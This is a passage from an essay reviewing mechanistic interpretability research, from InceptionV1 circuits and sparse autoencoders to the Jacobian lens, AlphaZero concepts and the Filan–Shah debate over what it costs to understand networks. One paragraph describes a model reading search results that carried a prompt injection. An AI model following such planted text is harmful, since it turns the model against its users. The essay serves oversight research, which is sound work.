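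These two papers are the best evidence for Filan's guess. The network is recurrent, was trained by reinforcement learning and plans, so it combines three of the features that people had raised against Olah, and researchers could still describe much of its algorithm in familiar terms. But Sokoban made this easier because its plans can be laid out on the board. A convolutional network preserves the layout of its input, so it stores the part of the plan that concerns a square at that square, and the researchers knew where to look. A plan for winning an argument or completing a software project has no such spatial layout. Taufeeque and colleagues also described their reverse engineering as partial, even though the network is small and plays only one game.

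### From InceptionV1 to transformers

The Circuits thread, a series of articles that Olah's team began publishing in *Distill* in March 2020, contained the boldest claim that lessons would carry over. In *Zoom In*, the opening article, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims that they called speculative. The first was that features are the basic units of neural networks and that people can understand them. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. The third, which they called universality, was that similar features and circuits form "across models and tasks".

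They supported the claim about features with seven kinds of evidence that certain units in InceptionV1 detect curves. Images optimized to activate the units contained curves, as did the photographs that activated them most. Artificial curves activated them only near the right angle. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one unit gradually stopped responding and the unit for the next angle started. The remaining evidence came from the weights: how earlier units combine to detect a curve, how later units use the result to detect circles and spirals, and the hand-built copy described earlier. The team also found units that nobody had been looking for, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. In retrospect, these made sense as a way to find the edge of an object against a blurred background.

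The evidence for universality was much weaker, and Olah and colleagues called it anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and a few other simple features in several networks, including some trained to recognize places instead of objects. All were vision networks. The team admitted that if universality were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few models that matter to society and "hope they stop changing every year".

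By the end of 2021, Olah was at Anthropic, where Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) tried to do for language models what the Circuits thread had done for the image classifier InceptionV1. They presented this work in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Almost all leading language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a text, and each layer reads these vectors and adds something to them. The running total is called the residual stream, and the model predicts the next token from its final value.

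Some of the additions come from attention heads, which move information between tokens and have no counterpart in InceptionV1. The output of a head for token i is

hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the vector of token j, Aᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j, and the matrices W_O and W_V determine what the head copies. The model computes A separately from the text, so researchers can ask where a head gets its information from and what it does with the information as two different questions.

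Elhage and colleagues studied attention-only transformers with at most two layers, whereas GPT-3 has 96. In the two-layer models they found "induction heads", which continue a pattern that has occurred before. Suppose the name "Dursley" appeared earlier in a story as the tokens "Durs" and "ley", and the story has now reached "Durs" again. A head in the first layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it. An induction head in the second layer searches these marks for "Durs", finds the mark on the earlier "ley" and makes "ley" more likely as the next token.

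The researchers confirmed the mechanism of induction heads in the weights, then tested the heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right positions, although the sequence had no patterns of ordinary language to help them. The researchers also found induction heads in large models. The mechanism is a circuit in the Circuits thread's sense, because people can identify its parts and test its function, and it occurs in a kind of model that critics had expected to be different. Like the thread, the work required an explanation to predict what happens when someone changes the input or the network.

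The researchers nevertheless wrote that the approach "needs to be significantly rethought" for language models. In InceptionV1, every channel passes separately through a nonlinear step, so it makes sense to start by studying what each channel does. A language model's residual stream has no such step. Rotating all its vectors and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no reason to expect its individual numbers to mean anything. Layers can also affect much later layers by adding to the stream those layers read from, so researchers have to multiply weight matrices together to see which parts affect one another.

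Ordinary transformers also contain layers of neurons called MLPs, which hold about two-thirds of a standard model's parameters. The team "had limited success finding" neurons in these layers that they could interpret, although individual neurons would be a sensible place to start. They concluded that their methods could explain less than a third of such a model, because many attention heads interact with the MLP layers. So at the end of 2021, people who had said that language would be different from vision were right about most of the model.

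### From neurons to directions

Olah's team had seen a reason for this in InceptionV1. One layer has a unit that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, instead of keeping a separate car detector. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suspected that it saves neurons, since context usually distinguishes the two features as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. Superposition also makes weights hard to interpret, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections.

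A made-up example with two neurons and three features shows how this can work. Give the features these directions:

cars = (1, 0), dogs = (−0.5, 0.87), boats = (−0.5, −0.87)

If there is only a car, the activations are (1, 0). A later layer can test for each feature by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the results. This gives 1 for cars and −0.5 for both dogs and boats, and setting negative numbers to zero leaves only the car. If there is a car and a dog, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the same test gives only about 0.5 for each. The arrangement works well when few features are active at once. But someone who looked at the first neuron alone would see it rise for cars and fall for both dogs and boats, and would have trouble saying what it detects.

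Researchers therefore needed a way to find the directions without knowing the features in advance. A sparse autoencoder does this by learning to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of parts. Given an activation vector x, it computes

f = max(0, W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_d is that feature's direction. There are usually many more features than neurons. The weights W_e and W_d and the constants b_e and b_d come from training on a large number of activations to make

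‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

as small as possible. The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding x. The second penalizes total feature strength, which pushes most features to zero, and λ sets the balance. A high λ leaves fewer active features to interpret, but more of the original activation goes missing.

The autoencoder learns features without labels, and researchers name each one afterwards, usually by reading passages that activate it strongly. This has the same weakness as looking at photographs that activate a unit in an image classifier, because a feature that seems to respond to legal contracts might really respond to long sentences. For InceptionV1, optimized images had helped to guard against this mistake. With language models, researchers instead strengthen or suppress the feature and watch how the model's output changes. Such tests are also the main protection against features that look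 meaningful but that the model doesn't use, which can arise because the objective above only rewards rebuilding the activations.

The 2020 article already treated features as directions, defining them as combinations of neurons in a layer, and expressed the hope that someone could "unfold" mixed neurons into pure features. Researchers gave up only the expectation that a single neuron would usually be enough. The same tool then proved useful for vision, where it found curve detectors in InceptionV1, so work on language had forced researchers to make a change that work on image classifiers had needed all along. This weakens the objection that vision and language are different in kind, but it also weakens Olah's case, because years of careful work on one vision model had not produced the method that language models required.

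### Plans and unspoken words in language models

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used features of this general kind to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes its answers. They built replacement models like those described earlier and graphed which features influenced which others on a particular prompt.

In one experiment, the model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it had written any of the second line, which then ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they put in a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". The model had planned the ending before writing the line, although the researchers had expected it to write word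 by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

This is planning, though only over a single line, and it happened in a language model that nobody had built to be easy to interpret. However, the researchers said their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they described in detail were successes. Because the replacement models copy the original's attention patterns, they can show that information moved from one word to another, but often not why the model attended to the word it came from.

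Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, approached the problem from the output. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. For a layer ℓ they measure how a small change in the residual stream h at one token affects the final layer at that token and all later ones. They average this over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

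J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

They can then turn any activation in that layer into a ranked list of words:

scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J h_ℓ))

Here W_U is the model's own matrix for converting its final vectors into token scores, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging matters because a calculation on a single prompt would mix what an activation generally disposes the model to say with how the model uses it in that prompt.

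Feature visualization also uses a gradient, but that gradient runs from a unit back to the image, and the result is a picture people can read. The Jacobian lens uses the gradient from an activation forward to the output, and the result is words. This partly answers Shah. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the raw sequence of a protein, which most people cannot read, the lens listed words for the protein's biological function. But it did not show how the model had identified that function, and it can only list words that people already have.

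On other prompts, the lens listed words that appeared in neither the input nor the answer. When the model was asked to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted, but the lens showed "halfway" and "done" during the count, along with words about thoughts and consciousness. In a case closer to an agent's work, the model read search results that contained a prompt injection, which is text planted to make it follow someone else's instructions, and the lens showed that the model had recognized the injection.

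The researchers also tested whether these representations affect the model's behavior. In its summary of the work, Anthropic reported that once "France" is active in this form, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers suppressed the whole set of such representations, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

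In another experiment, they trained a model to state certain ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behavior improved even when nobody interrupted, although they had not trained that behavior directly. Removing the new representations mostly reversed the improvement. The buzzsaw experiment used the same kind of reasoning, in which researchers identify a direction, remove it and check that a specific ability disappears.

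Gurnee and colleagues called the lens an imperfect tool that captures the underlying structure only approximately and incompletely. Its output is mostly noise in about the first third of the model. Its basic form covers only concepts that a single token can express, though the researchers tried extending it to longer phrases. The lens does not read most of the model's features, including those the model uses for grammar and for recalling simple facts.

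Most of the evidence also comes from the company that built the model. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains responses from invited experts, among them Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of the human brain that inspired the work. Such commentary can test the interpretation but does not repeat the experiments. *J-Space*, an explanation published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, however, reproduced a small example on an open model.

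Agents are still difficult to explain, partly because of the old problem of recurrence. A transformer does not loop while producing a single token, but a model that writes out its reasoning or uses tools reads its own earlier output at every step, so one decision can depend on thousands of tokens and on replies from the outside world. The rhyme experiment followed a plan across one line, and the Jacobian lens gives a separate list of words for each layer and token. To explain a long task this way, an engineer would have to connect a very large number of these lists, and would still miss any computation not in a form the lens can read.

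## Whether more capable models have clearer or stranger concepts

Critics could also worry that a system that outperforms people, whether it handles images, text or plans, may rely on concepts that people lack and so be harder to understand. Olah thought networks would become easier to understand as they improved, up to roughly human ability, and harder after that.

### Olah's curve

Olah liked to explain this with a graph, which evhub included in his post. It shows Olah's guess about how the ease of understanding models changes as they get stronger.

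The curve begins with simple models, which people can understand. For example, a linear regression that predicts house prices has a coefficient for each input, so anyone can see how much an extra bedroom adds to the predicted price. Few people dispute this part of the curve, although a regression with thousands of overlapping inputs can also be hard to read.

Somewhat stronger models are much messier. Olah's theory was that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they use confused ones that don't quite match anything real. With more capacity, the concepts become crisper and easier for people to recognize. He expected this to continue until around human-level performance. He thought models past that point would still have crisp concepts, but increasingly alien ones.

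His evidence was that the better networks he had studied tended to have clearer concepts. InceptionV1, for instance, was easier to interpret than AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012.

Hubinger wrote that if the curve is right, interpretability should be useful up to and including AGI, though perhaps not far past it. He thought that would still help a lot if AI improves gradually. He also suspected that the curve's final decline came from assuming a human overseer, and that an amplified overseer might avoid it.

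A commenter called Ofer asked where AlphaGo Zero, a program that had taught itself to play Go far better than any person, would sit on the curve. Olah said he could offer only "wild speculation" without spending a lot of time examining it. He thought it must have abstractions that human players neither have nor anticipate, but he hoped people could understand them with effort. He expected the decline to look like this in general, with abstractions that take more and more work to understand but are extremely useful to anyone who can absorb them.

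He added that even ordinary vision models seem to have unfamiliar abstractions until someone studies them for a long time, and that he had learned more than he needed to know about telling dog breeds apart from studying networks trained on ImageNet photographs. This makes the stages less distinct than the graph suggests. If ordinary image classifiers already had concepts that were new to the person studying them, whether a concept counts as alien depends partly on how much people have studied it.

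### Shah's forecast

Shah had made a similar forecast in August 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. He expected AI systems to become easier to understand as they became more powerful, because they would learn features broadly similar to the ones people use. In a later newsletter, he noted that this was close to Olah's view, which he had not known about when he gave the interview.

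Shah's reason was that a system trained to make predictions about only a narrow range of inputs can rely on many features that work there and nowhere else. People don't use those features because they deal with a much wider range of situations. He joked that late layers of image classifiers seem to contain detectors for "lemon tennis balls". He thought systems trained more broadly would come to represent objects, causes, three-dimensional space, agency, wanting and deception, because these are useful for modeling the world. Researchers might then find a neuron that detects whether one person in a conversation is trying to deceive the other.

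Robert Long, one of the interviewers, asked why AI systems would not move past human features to a better set. Shah thought they eventually would, but only after learning the human ones. He admitted this was mostly intuition. He limited the forecast to systems about ten times as intelligent as people, a measure he called a terrible way to put it. For anything stronger, he proposed that people ask those systems for help.

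Later work on language models supports part of this. The Jacobian lens, for example, showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognized that text planted in its search results was an attempt to manipulate it. But the lens is limited to existing words, so it would miss an alien concept even if the model relied on one. The result shows that a capable model has some of the concepts Shah named, but not what share of its concepts are like that.

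### Filan's objections

Filan reviewed evhub's post for LessWrong's retrospective on 2019 and was not convinced by the curve. He agreed that stronger image classifiers appear to have concepts closer to human ones, but thought this was weak evidence. He argued that it is hard to reason confidently about a concept without knowing how the network constructs it. For example, a unit that responds to dogs in every picture a researcher tries may be detecting something that usually appears with dogs.

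The comparison is also weak evidence, because evhub named only one pair of networks, and they differ in many ways besides strength. It doesn't fit easily with Olah's theory about capacity, since InceptionV1 has about a twelfth as many parameters as AlexNet. If InceptionV1's concepts are clearer, the cause must be its depth, design or training rather than its number of weights.

Filan also pointed out that a system's concepts can be easy to understand but hard to find. People easily understand human concepts, but neuroscientists still struggle to recover them from the brain's wiring and chemistry. Even a complete map of someone's neurons would not show where to look for their concept of a chair.

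This is Filan's most important objection, because it applies even if Olah and Shah are right about which concepts models will learn. It also makes the curve harder to test, because when researchers can't make sense of a unit, the network may have either a confused concept or a clear one that they haven't isolated.

Filan's remaining objection was that feature visualization produces bizarre pictures when the search is unconstrained, which he took as a sign that researchers did not really understand what the neurons represent. Olah's team could answer that they checked their pictures against photographs, but they had not measured how well such pictures help other people predict what a neuron will do.

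### How well people can read newer vision models

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) measured how well people could interpret individual units in nine networks. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit as strongly as possible and nine that activated it as little as possible. They then picked which of two new photographs they thought would activate the unit more, and guessing would be right half the time. The example images were photographs in one version of the test and feature visualizations in another.

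The smallest network, InceptionV1 (which the researchers called GoogLeNet), had 6.8 million parameters, and the largest had 89 million. Thirty people judged each of 767 units, which were picked at random from selected layers. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all their quality checks.

When the examples were photographs, people were right about 80 percent of the time, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. None of the newer networks was easier to read than InceptionV1, and two of the most recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did somewhat worse. Networks that were more accurate, or whose decisions were more like people's, were no easier to read.

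Some of the networks were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million, and on average their units were no easier to read. But their later layers were clearly more readable than their earlier ones, a pattern that was much weaker in the same designs trained on less data. Broader data may therefore have made the more abstract features in Shah's explanation easier to read, while making simpler ones harder to read.

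For two of the networks, the researchers then made the test a little harder by replacing the photographs that activated a unit most and least with less extreme ones, from around the 99th percentile of its activations. Scores fell sharply, and for people who had seen only feature visualizations they fell almost to chance. This supports Filan's doubt about the visualizations, because it suggests that people could often recognize the images that activated a unit most without understanding how the unit behaves in general.

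The study counts against the idea that single units become easier to read as vision networks improve, at least from InceptionV1 onward. It does not test Olah's example, because AlexNet was not among the nine networks. The comparison may also favor InceptionV1, because researchers had developed feature visualization mostly on that network and because Zimmermann and colleagues took its units only from the last layer of each building block. Because they studied single units, they could not tell whether newer networks have worse concepts or just spread good ones over more units.

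*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this last problem and also found a flaw in the test. It repeated the task for two of the networks but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's range, which give almost no information about what the unit detects. People should have had to guess, but they were still right 60.0 percent of the time for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer, apparently because they could rule out one photograph by looking at the examples that did not activate the unit.

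This is enough to change the models' ranking. In the original study, people scored 83 percent on ResNet-50 and 80 percent on the transformer, but the transformer ranks higher when each score is compared with its own baseline. Small differences in the 2023 results therefore mean little, though the lack of any large improvement is harder to dismiss.

Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features in six vision transformers. Two of these had learned from labelled photographs, as InceptionV1 had. The other four were foundation models, which learn from large collections of images without such labels so that people can adapt them to many tasks. Participants saw a synthetic picture, nine photographs that activated a feature and maps of where it was active in them. They then had to click on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to appear. The researchers scored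 each click as

s = 0.5 · p/m if p < m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise

where p is the share of the photograph in which the feature is no more active than at the click, and m is the same share for its average activation. A click on a spot of average activity scores 0.5, which the researchers treat as chance. Suppose that the average is higher than the activity in 60 percent of the photograph, and someone clicks on a spot that beats 90 percent. The score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3/0.4, or about 0.88. This keeps features that cover half an image from looking easier than those that cover a small part of it.

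The larger label-trained transformer had a median score of 86 on a scale from 0 to 100. Foundation models of about the same size scored between 71 and 79.7. When other participants described the features in words, their descriptions of the foundation models' features matched the images less well, and they agreed with one another less. The researchers suggested that foundation models might be developing "superhuman" features, which work well but which people cannot easily understand.

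That would fit the last stage of Olah's curve, but the training and testing methods offer a simpler explanation. The label-trained transformers had learned to sort photographs into a thousand categories that people had chosen, and the researchers tested the features that mattered most for that sorting. This very likely made their features more like human concepts. Within the label-trained pair, the larger network was better on clicking and agreement and about equal on the match between descriptions and images, which is slight evidence for the rising part of the curve.

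Colin and colleagues found no significant link between how readable the six networks were and how well they performed on any of three tasks. But with only six networks, a correlation has to be very strong to be significant, so performance could still affect readability. People understood features better when the features were active in a small part of the image, and when the network grouped things into broad categories much as people do. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, was among the easiest foundation models to read. This suggests that developers may have more influence over readability than a single curve relating it to performance would imply.

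People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, even though it came last on the clicking test and on agreement between descriptions. This is a problem for judging readability by impression, as Olah had to in 2019.

The best support for Olah's rising stage comes from *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which used automatic measures of how clear and how mixed a network's concepts are, after checking them against human judgments. Smaller and less accurate convolutional networks usually scored as less interpretable, as Olah would have predicted. But so did vision transformers, many of which are very capable.

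The studies suggest that weak vision networks do have more confused concepts, but they don't show concepts getting steadily clearer as networks approach human ability. Newer networks may already be at the peak of the curve or past it, since networks like InceptionV1 were close to human accuracy at sorting photographs. But there is no agreed scale of ability, so a network's position on the curve depends on the task used to measure it, which makes the curve easy to fit to almost any result.

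### Human and new concepts in a chess program

A game-playing system is a better test of the last two stages because its ability relative to people is clear. AlphaZero, the successor to the program Ofer asked about, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It never saw a human game, so any human concepts in it did not come from copying people. It plays chess better than any person when its network is combined with a search through possible moves.

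McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained probes on the network's activations to look for human concepts. These ranged from simple ones, such as whether a player has a pawn that no enemy pawn can stop, to the overall evaluation of a position. The probes could predict many of the concepts, often more accurately than probes trained on the board itself, which suggests that the network had computed the relevant information. Early in training, the value AlphaZero gave a position depended mainly on which pieces each side had. King safety and piece mobility became important only later. A second training run developed in much the same way.

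This is good evidence for Shah's claim that systems tend to pass through human concepts, and against the idea that a superhuman system must be alien throughout. But the predictions tended to be incomplete, so the network's version of a concept was not quite the human one. The probes also showed only that the information was present, not that AlphaZero used it to choose moves. They could find only concepts people had already defined, so they could not show how much else the network had learned.

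Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, went looking for the rest. They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because these were likely to involve something it had learned late in training. For each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered, and looked for a direction v in the network that separated them. In the simplest case, they solved

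minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every move t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activations after t moves of the better and the worse line. The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and making it small leaves most of them at zero. The idea is that if AlphaZero prefers one plan because it gains space, say, then v should point toward positions with more space.

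Most directions found this way are of little interest because they represent something people already know or apply to only one position. The researchers therefore tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right moves in positions illustrating it. They kept the concept if training on some of these positions helped that version with others it had not seen. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts because AlphaZero's games did not account for them better than games between strong human players did.

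Four leading grandmasters, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried to learn some of the concepts. Each attempted four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred moves for those puzzles, and then attempted new ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The counts below follow from the percentages Schut and colleagues reported.

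| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24. But the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before, and the new puzzles may have been easier than the old ones. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared it with a student trained on unrelated positions, but no grandmaster practised on unrelated puzzles. Some of the improvement could therefore come from getting used to AlphaZero's style in general.

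The grandmasters' comments make the result more convincing. In one puzzle, AlphaZero's plan was to move a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreat the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. The pawn move weakened the opponent's position enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster called the idea clever. This grandmaster had at first solved none of the four puzzles for that concept, but then solved two of the four new ones. The grandmasters described other moves as new or unnatural.

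Another concept involved giving up material for space. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a first-round puzzle without seeing all the reasons for it, but rejected the right move in a later puzzle because the opponent could keep an extra pawn. The researchers thought this concept might be inherently difficult or take more examples to learn.

With effort, experts can learn at least some of what a superhuman system has learned, which is something like what Olah had hoped for when he answered Ofer. The chess study is also a small success for microscope AI, which Filan had doubted after seeing nothing similar in Go. But the concepts do not look very alien. Schut and colleagues thought the main difference was that AlphaZero weighs familiar considerations differently. It gives less weight to material and more to space, and it more readily departs from rules of thumb that players learn as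 beginners.

It is also unclear whether the concepts are well defined. The researchers taught them through examples to avoid putting them into words, and when they did describe the concept behind the bishop move, they had to combine better piece placement, restricting the opponent and exploiting tactical weaknesses. A chess player can benefit from a pattern like that without being able to define it, but someone auditing an AI system would need to know what the pattern is and when the system will act on it. Even the top grandmasters in the study still chose a different move from AlphaZero in more than half of the final puzzles.

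## Whether the work of understanding can keep pace with model size

The grandmasters in the chess study each worked on three or four concepts from one program. A large model may use millions of concepts, so even if people could understand each one, the work might cost more than anyone would pay. Shah made this objection most fully in early 2020, in a long exchange with Filan, who wanted developers to understand whole networks before releasing them.

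### What Filan asked for

Filan had described his goal in a post that the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) announced on June 10, 2018, in *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning*. He wanted tools that express a trained network's algorithm in something like pseudocode, a program written loosely enough for people to read. Developers could study the pseudocode without running the network. The top level might use operations such as "sort" or "detect cats". Each operation would have its own pseudocode, and so on down to pieces of the network that someone could work out with pen and paper within an hour.

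Replacing every operation with its pseudocode, level by level, should reproduce the original network, or one so close that the differences don't matter. In case they did matter, Filan thought developers should deploy the reconstructed network instead of the original. This is safer than Goh's later test of equal accuracy, because the deployed network would be the one people had read.

The pseudocode also had to divide the network into informative parts. Splitting a 256-layer classifier into its first 128 layers and its last 128 would be perfectly faithful to the network but would explain nothing. Filan wanted the pseudocode to show, for example, how edge detectors help find floppy ears and how finding those ears helps classify the image.

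A feature visualization gives much less than this. The pictures for unit 143 suggest that it responds to fur, but they don't show how the network detects fur or what it does with the result. Filan still thought researchers could use visualization to find out roughly what some operations do when they might be too complicated to break down, such as recognizing a laptop by sight. The pseudocode would at least show where the network uses those operations.

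Like Olah and Goh, Filan wanted to know the network's own algorithm, not a readable approximation of it. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* makes the same distinction.

A system's explanations of its individual decisions would not be enough either. One commenter asked Filan to imagine a person and a program playing chess. The person says they moved their queen to be more aggressive, and the program reports that it searched 918,912 moves and countermoves and chose the one with the smallest possible loss. Filan thought the person's answer would reveal more about mistakes in chess, while the program's would reveal more about mistakes in reasoning. The program's answer was also less likely to be made up after the fact and easier to apply to other positions.

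In 2023 Filan added a note saying that conversations with Olah, and Olah's early experiments on circuits, had likely influenced the post. The two men therefore had much the same goal. In 2024 Bereska and Gavves still described the field as aiming to specify a network's computation completely, possibly in a form as explicit as pseudocode.

Wei Dai doubted from the start that this was practical. He pointed out that programmers often find it easier to write new code than to understand someone else's. He had once completely rewritten some data compression code because he could not find a bug in it, and his version was easier to understand but significantly slower. He expected pseudocode for a human-level AI to have so many interacting modules that no team could follow it, like "spaghetti code written by a superintelligence". He thought training for readability as well as ability would be much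 harder, and perhaps impossible.

### The laptop and the 99 percent

In March 2020 Filan proposed that developers use this kind of transparency to judge, before deployment, whether a system could cause human extinction and might try to. Shah agreed that the research was useful and that more people should do it, but he did not believe it would prevent a catastrophe in this way, because he thought the understanding Filan wanted would be incredibly difficult to get.

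Shah compared a neural network to a laptop. He had a lot of training in computer science but did not think he understood how a laptop works at this level, even though engineers design laptops to be understood and teachers have put great effort into explaining them, neither of which is true of neural networks.

Filan answered that only a system's developers need to understand it, and that as far as he knew, laptop makers do understand their laptops. Shah said he would be shocked if anyone knew how a laptop loads a website, down to the individual logic gates. Filan replied that nobody has to know all of it, as long as different people understand the different subsystems and someone understands how they combine. Shah then dropped the comparison, saying he had only meant to convey that the task is hard.

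Another commenter pointed out that laptops did not fall out of the sky, and that people came to understand them by developing them over many years. Shah thought that whether the same would happen with AI depended on how developers build it. If they train small networks one at a time, understand each and combine them, they can understand the result as a laptop maker does, but they will probably fall behind competitors who train everything at once. If they train one large network and only then try to understand it, they are like someone whose laptop did fall out of the sky. As a compromise, he suggested that developers train a moderately capable system all at once, work out what its modules do and reuse them in a smarter one.

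Shah's other argument was about cost. He estimated that human effort already made up more than 99 percent of the cost of an image classifier that people understand, since Olah's team had spent years on a single network and was only "maybe getting close" to understanding it. In the best case, where a network divides neatly into modules, the effort would grow in proportion to the network's size, and he wrote that an AI system people understood would still cost 100 times as much as one they did not. Shah thought the effort would probably grow faster than that, because he did not expect people to find such modules easily even where they existed.

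When Filan asked about the figure of 100, Shah said he had "pulled a number out of nowhere" and that an estimate from actual spending would be far higher. Training a classifier on ImageNet cost about $50. People had spent perhaps ten person-years understanding one, which at $250,000 a year comes to $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the cost of training. Shah thought that counting the researchers' time building the classifier would lower this ratio by at most a factor of two, and that counting the cost of tuning its settings would lower it by at most another factor of two. Counting the cost of collecting the data might lower it by a factor of ten. With all three corrections, understanding would still cost 1,250 times as much as training.

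This estimate is rough in ways that favor Shah. Olah's team was inventing its methods as it went, and both men expected later projects to be cheaper. Training a classifier had also become very cheap by 2020, which raises the ratio without making the network harder to understand. But even a much smaller ratio would be a problem, since at 50,000, understanding a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $5 trillion.

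### Linear or faster

The growth rates matter as much as the starting ratio. As an illustration, suppose that understanding a model costs 99 times as much as training it, so that the total is 100 times the cost of training. For a model m times larger,

total / training cost = 1 + (99/s) · m^(p − q)

where labor grows as size to the power p, training cost grows as size to the power q, and automation makes the labor s times cheaper. For a model 100 times larger, this gives:

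| Labor grows as | Training cost grows as | Total, without automation | Total, with labor 1,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| size | size | 100 | 1.1 |
| size^1.5 | size | 991 | 2.0 |
| size | size^1.6 | 7.2 | 1.01 |
| size^1.5 | size^1.6 | 63 | 1.06 |

The first row is Shah's best case, in which the understood model always costs 100 times as much as training alone. In the second row, labor grows faster than model size, and the total rises to 991 times the cost of training. A thousandfold saving makes both affordable at this scale. But the saving happens only once, while the multiple in the second row keeps rising as models grow. For a model 10,000 times larger than the first, the total would be about 11 times the cost of training even with the saving.

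The other two rows reflect a point from Filan, who did not see why linear growth in labor should keep the ratio at 100, because training should grow faster than linearly. A larger network needs more computation for each training step and probably more steps. The discussion then used published measurements of language models, in which prediction error falls as C^(−0.05) when only computation C is limited, and as N^(−0.08) when only the number of parameters N is. Setting these two errors equal makes C grow as N^1.6. Shah thought this was a reasonable estimate and conceded that understanding might then take less effort relative to training, though he doubted it. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) later found that developers should increase a model's size and its training data at the same rate, which makes q about 2 and strengthens Filan's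 point.

So labor could grow faster than linearly and still become a smaller share of the cost. Neither Filan nor Shah could have had a measurement of p, because people had come close to understanding only one large network.

Filan's own, more basic worry was that it might be impossible to extract some of the necessary information from a typical network in polynomial time. The work would then grow faster than any fixed power of the network's size, and reducing it by a constant factor would not help for long. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists tractability among the main criticisms of the field and cites a 2024 paper in which Adolfi and colleagues proved that many versions of the search for a circuit are intractable in the worst case. Trained networks may be much easier than the worst case, so the proof shows only that no method can be both fast and guaranteed to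 work on every network.

### Training networks to be easier to understand

Filan's main answer to the objection that larger networks would take too much work to understand was that developers could change the networks. He was working on ways to make them modular, and hoped to add a penalty during training to make them easier to understand with little or no loss of ability. He cited a paper that used a similar approach to train networks to behave like small decision trees, which people can read as a series of yes-or-no questions.

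Shah found that the method worked only on simple tasks. On the hardest one, recognizing certain consonants in recorded speech, the neural network scored about 0.95 and the decision tree about 0.75, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect system scores 1. Filan agreed that the method did not work very well, but it was the first paper of its kind.

Shah also expected that people's descriptions of modules would be slightly wrong, and that these errors would hide problems as the descriptions built on one another. Filan suggested retraining each module to fit its description better. If developers did this separately for each module, the remaining errors would hopefully be unrelated, and the system would perform a little worse rather than fail catastrophically. Shah guessed that this would not work very well, because a module might have no simple description that was accurate.

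Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) tested part of the plan in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. They measured how well a network divides into groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. Trained networks were usually more divisible than untrained ones, and they could make simple networks more divisible with little loss of accuracy. This supports Filan on modularity, but a separate group of neurons may still be impossible to understand.

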